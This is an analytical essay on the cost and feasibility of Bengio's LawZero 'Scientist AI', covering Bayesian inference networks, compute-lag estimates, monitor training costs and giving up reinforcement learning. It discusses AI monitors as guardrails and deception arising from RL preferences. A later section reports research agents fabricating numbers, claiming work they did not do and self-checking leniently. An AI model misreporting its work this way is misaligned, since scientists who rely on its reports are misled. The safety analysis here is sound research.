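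A Scientist AI would also have to change the theory between queries. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) comes closest to this, with a network of only 4.55 million weights. The network takes in the data and a description of the model, written as a list of typed parts such as "bell-curve prior" or "yes/no observation". It covers models with up to 16 unknowns and was trained on datasets of up to 256 observations. After importance sampling, it matched the accuracy of much longer MCMC runs with a fraction of the computation.

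The network achieves this range by restricting the form of the models it handles. Every observation must depend on one shared set of unknowns, each part of the model must come from a fixed list, and a new type of observation needs a small extra module with its own training. The output is always a single bell curve. If the true posterior has equal peaks at −3 and 3, the best bell curve is centred on 0, where the posterior probability is low, and importance sampling has to correct the error. According to Ko and Domke, an earlier method, Masked Language Inference, accepts the text of any probabilistic program but matches MCMC only after further fitting to each task.

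### Testing for a universal engine

Bengio's inference machine would have to accept any theory and any question, written in ordinary sentences, without retraining. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) wrote a separate probabilistic program for each of many everyday scenarios, calculated the posterior, and trained a language model with 8 billion weights to give the same probabilities directly. It then tested the model on other types of inference. The inference machine would need this kind of transfer, but success on short scenarios would not show that the method works on long theories.

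*OneFlowSBI*, described earlier, has a good design for measuring how generality affects performance. It compares two versions of Simformer that differ only in the queries they are trained on. One learns every type of query and the other learns only the posterior over the parameters, so any gap between them on that posterior is due to generality. Researchers could run a similar test for theories by training one network on 10, 100 and then 1,000 families of programs, and finding how large it must be each time to match a specialist on every family. If a specialist needs a million weights and the general network needs 20 million for 1,000 families, the general network has learned methods that carry over between families. If it needs a billion, it is no smaller than 1,000 specialists combined.

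The researchers should leave some families out of training. They could train on programs of up to 10 instructions and test on programs of 20, with at most 20 yes/no unknowns in each so that they can calculate the exact answers. They should also write each test program in several equivalent ways, since a reliable engine must give the same answer to all of them. This check needs no exact answer, so it would still work on theories too large to solve.

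## How large a cost penalty a Bayesian system could carry

Most ways of approximating a posterior need extra compute, and nobody has measured how much a full Scientist AI would need. The amount it could tolerate depends on how fast the frontier is moving, because that speed determines how many months or years behind the leaders the extra compute would put it.

### From extra compute to months behind

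According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from a research institute that tracks the field, the compute that goes into training frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. That means it doubles every 5.2 months. Suppose a Bayesian system needs c times as much training compute as an ordinary model of equal capability. A developer with as much compute as the leading companies would then get a system that matches an ordinary model trained with 1/c of that compute. The leading companies were training such models some time ago:

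lag in months = 12 × log(c) / log(g)

Here g is the factor by which frontier compute grows each year. With c = 2 and g = 5, the lag is 12 × 0.693/1.609, or about 5 months. The table gives the lag in months for other values.

| Compute penalty | Frontier grows 6× a year | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 times | 15 | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 times | 20 | 22 | 26 | 39 |
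| 500 times | 42 | 46 | 54 | 81 |

The penalties of 20 and 500 come from the earlier token example, with 4 and 100 sampled explanations per statement. Growth of 4 to 6 times a year is Epoch AI's 90% interval. The last column shows what happens if growth slows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI notes that the top companies may capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the total. A given penalty would then mean a longer lag, but the frontier would also advance less each month, so the gap in capability would be about the same.

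Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 22-month lag equals about 26 points.

The calculation assumes that capability depends only on training compute, that the penalty is the same at every scale, and that the developer has a frontier budget. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is 17 months behind before any Bayesian penalty, and a penalty of 2 adds another 5 months. Chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so a developer with a constant budget would need 1.7 years to offset a penalty of 2 and about 7.5 years to offset a penalty of 20.

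Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how much lag users will accept. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that they trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity. A compute penalty of 2.2 to 2.6 would produce the same lag. Many organisations use open-weight models despite this lag, so a Scientist AI with a penalty of about 2 could plausibly find users too. But the figure covers only cybersecurity, and people often choose open-weight models because they are private or cheap to run, whereas a Scientist AI would have to attract users with its honesty.

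### Paying for an agent and its monitor

A company that wants a Scientist AI as a guardrail has to train two models. Suppose it splits a fixed amount of training compute between an agent and an equally capable Scientist AI. With no Bayesian penalty, each gets half, which sets the agent back 5 months. With a penalty of 20, meaning the Scientist AI needs 20 times as much compute as the agent, the agent gets 1/21 of the total and falls about 23 months behind.

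Bengio replies that a guardrail can be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm, and this matters a lot. If an ordinary network could do the guardrail's job with a tenth of the agent's compute, a 20-fold penalty would mean the guardrail needed twice the agent's compute. The agent would get a third of the total and lag by 8 months. With a twofold penalty, it would lag by less than 2 months.

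Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that companies already pay double for a full-scale monitor. That is true of running the models, but not of training them if the monitor is a copy of the agent. Wiblin said that Anthropic monitors its Mythos model with Mythos itself because it found other models less capable. A company that does this trains only one model, so a Scientist AI would add the cost of a second training run.

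The extra run would provide an independent check on the agent. Wiblin saw a contradiction in trusting a model to monitor itself when the company does not trust it to act. He thought a less intelligent monitor built in a different way might be more likely to report problems, and Bengio agreed. The check would be less independent if a developer fine-tuned the monitor from the same pretrained network as the agent, because the two could share blind spots.

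### What LawZero can afford to test

By Bengio's April 2026 interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The full C$300 million would cover two or three days of that spending, though Anthropic's total presumably includes the compute for serving customers.

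Bengio plans to spend the smaller sum on a proof of concept to persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. In one experiment, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, using the Scientist AI's objective and data format. It would then compare the honesty and capability of each with those of an ordinary open-weight model of the same size, trained on the same data.

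A Predictor and an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, can still use different amounts of compute. If the Predictor equalled the ordinary model's scores after processing 20 times as many tokens, the two would appear tied, but the Predictor would carry a 20-fold compute penalty. To measure the penalty, LawZero would need ordinary models trained with several amounts of compute. It could then find the one that performs as well as the Predictor and compare the compute each used.

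It would also need to repeat the measurement at several sizes, because small models take far less compute to train than frontier models. A model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, over 8,000 times as many. If the penalty rose by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, a penalty of 4 in the small experiment would be about 10 at Grok 4's scale.

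The other experiment would fine-tune a larger pretrained model, preferably one not yet trained with reinforcement learning, with the Scientist AI's objective. Fine-tuning takes far less compute. If it covers 2% as many tokens as pretraining did, even a 20-fold overhead adds only 40% to the total, a lag of 2.5 months. Bengio hopes to see deceptive behaviour decline as fine-tuning continues, with no loss of capability.

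The fine-tuned model would lose the formal guarantee, because Bengio and colleagues' safety bound depends on where training starts. Suppose that with random starting weights, one in a billion Predictors at any level of training loss is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. A pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people, and Bengio worries that this includes their drive to preserve themselves. If one in 100 of the networks reachable from that starting point were dangerous, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio thinks the fine-tuned model would probably be safe anyway, but experiments would have to support that judgement.

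Bengio said LawZero had found that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models fall after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. A drop after fine-tuning with the new objective could therefore be a real loss of capability or just the correction of an inflated score. LawZero could tell which by fine-tuning a second copy on ordinary text for the same number of steps and testing both copies on questions written after the original model was trained.

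LawZero's Predictor paper (July 2026) proposed experiments but reported no results. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Waiting makes catching up more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, so a competitive run that costs $2 billion now would cost about $7 billion a year later.

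### Giving up reinforcement learning

Extra compute is only part of the possible penalty. The Predictor also has to do without reinforcement learning that gives a model preferences about future states of the world, a method that has greatly improved frontier models. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's training to depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, never on the consequences of its answers, because a system with such preferences might deceive people to bring those states about.

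Reinforcement learning produces large gains. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the effect on general capability. Since reasoning models appeared, the frontier has risen 14 points a year, while the best models without such reasoning have gained 6. After two years, the difference is 16 points, or about 14 months of frontier progress, which is the lag that a compute penalty of about 6 would cause.

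This probably overstates the loss to a Scientist AI. Companies moved their effort to reasoning models, so other models improved more slowly than they might have. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, and the Explainer would let a Scientist AI do the same. If a company used half its training compute for reinforcement learning, a Predictor that skipped it could have twice the pretraining compute for the same total.

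Bengio expects his system to reason better than models trained to produce chains of thought that lead to rewarded answers, since those chains can contain bad arguments. The Explainer's reasoning has to consist of separate statements, each with its own probability, like the checkable steps of a proof. He also says that pretraining, which his method resembles, works better than reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment offers some support because their Bayesian objective beat a standard reinforcement learning method, although the model had only 6 billion weights. The Predictor's dataset also includes proofs and program outputs, so the Predictor may lose less in mathematics and coding than in tasks that require acting.

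Wiblin raised the problem of turning knowledge into action. A year or two earlier, he said, models had enormous knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page, and it took a lot of extra training to make them useful. Bengio answered that once the Predictor has learned from the records of other agents, separate code could use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and to do harm.

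This would take a lot of computation at run time. With 20 candidate actions, two questions about each and 1,000 tokens per question, each step takes 40,000 tokens and a 100-step task takes 4 million. Also, a model that learns only from records of other agents gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The best records of long computer tasks probably come from agents trained by reinforcement learning, so a Scientist AI that relied on them would tend to lag behind the frontier in such tasks.

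### How reliable frontier agents are at research

A system that trails on benchmarks could still be worth using if the leading systems' work is unreliable. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open scientific problems. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed a total of 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

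Nine AI agents attempted every problem. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and the researchers could relaunch an agent up to five times to improve its work. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed at least one honesty check. The most common failures were papers that did not match their own code (90), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

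Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off the list of runs it launched. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but the program used the same list, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete. For any given agent, neither running time nor number of steps was clearly related to quality.

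A paper failed if it missed even one item. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and got the best scores. Inc. Russia reported that scientists agreed with the judge's assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. It also describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues on two unpublished research questions, in which the agents did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. According to R&D World, each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls.

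Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports a more favourable result from a larger study, in which 936 papers by AI agents scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence, but lower on novelty and significance. The same study found that reviews based only on a paper's text overlooked errors in the code. This makes the two findings easier to reconcile, because such reviews cannot detect a mismatch between a paper and its code.

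An honest predictor should reduce failures of this kind. Given the plan and the logs, a well-calibrated system would assign a low probability to every planned experiment having run. If scientists have to recheck everything an agent reports, they might accept a system several months behind the frontier in exchange for claims they can trust. However, no one has run the test on a Predictor, and checking a plan against a log may not require a Bayesian posterior.

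Ordinary agents are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the individual honesty checks, its successor Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8%. A Scientist AI that arrived 22 months behind would have to compete with agents that may have stopped making most of these errors.
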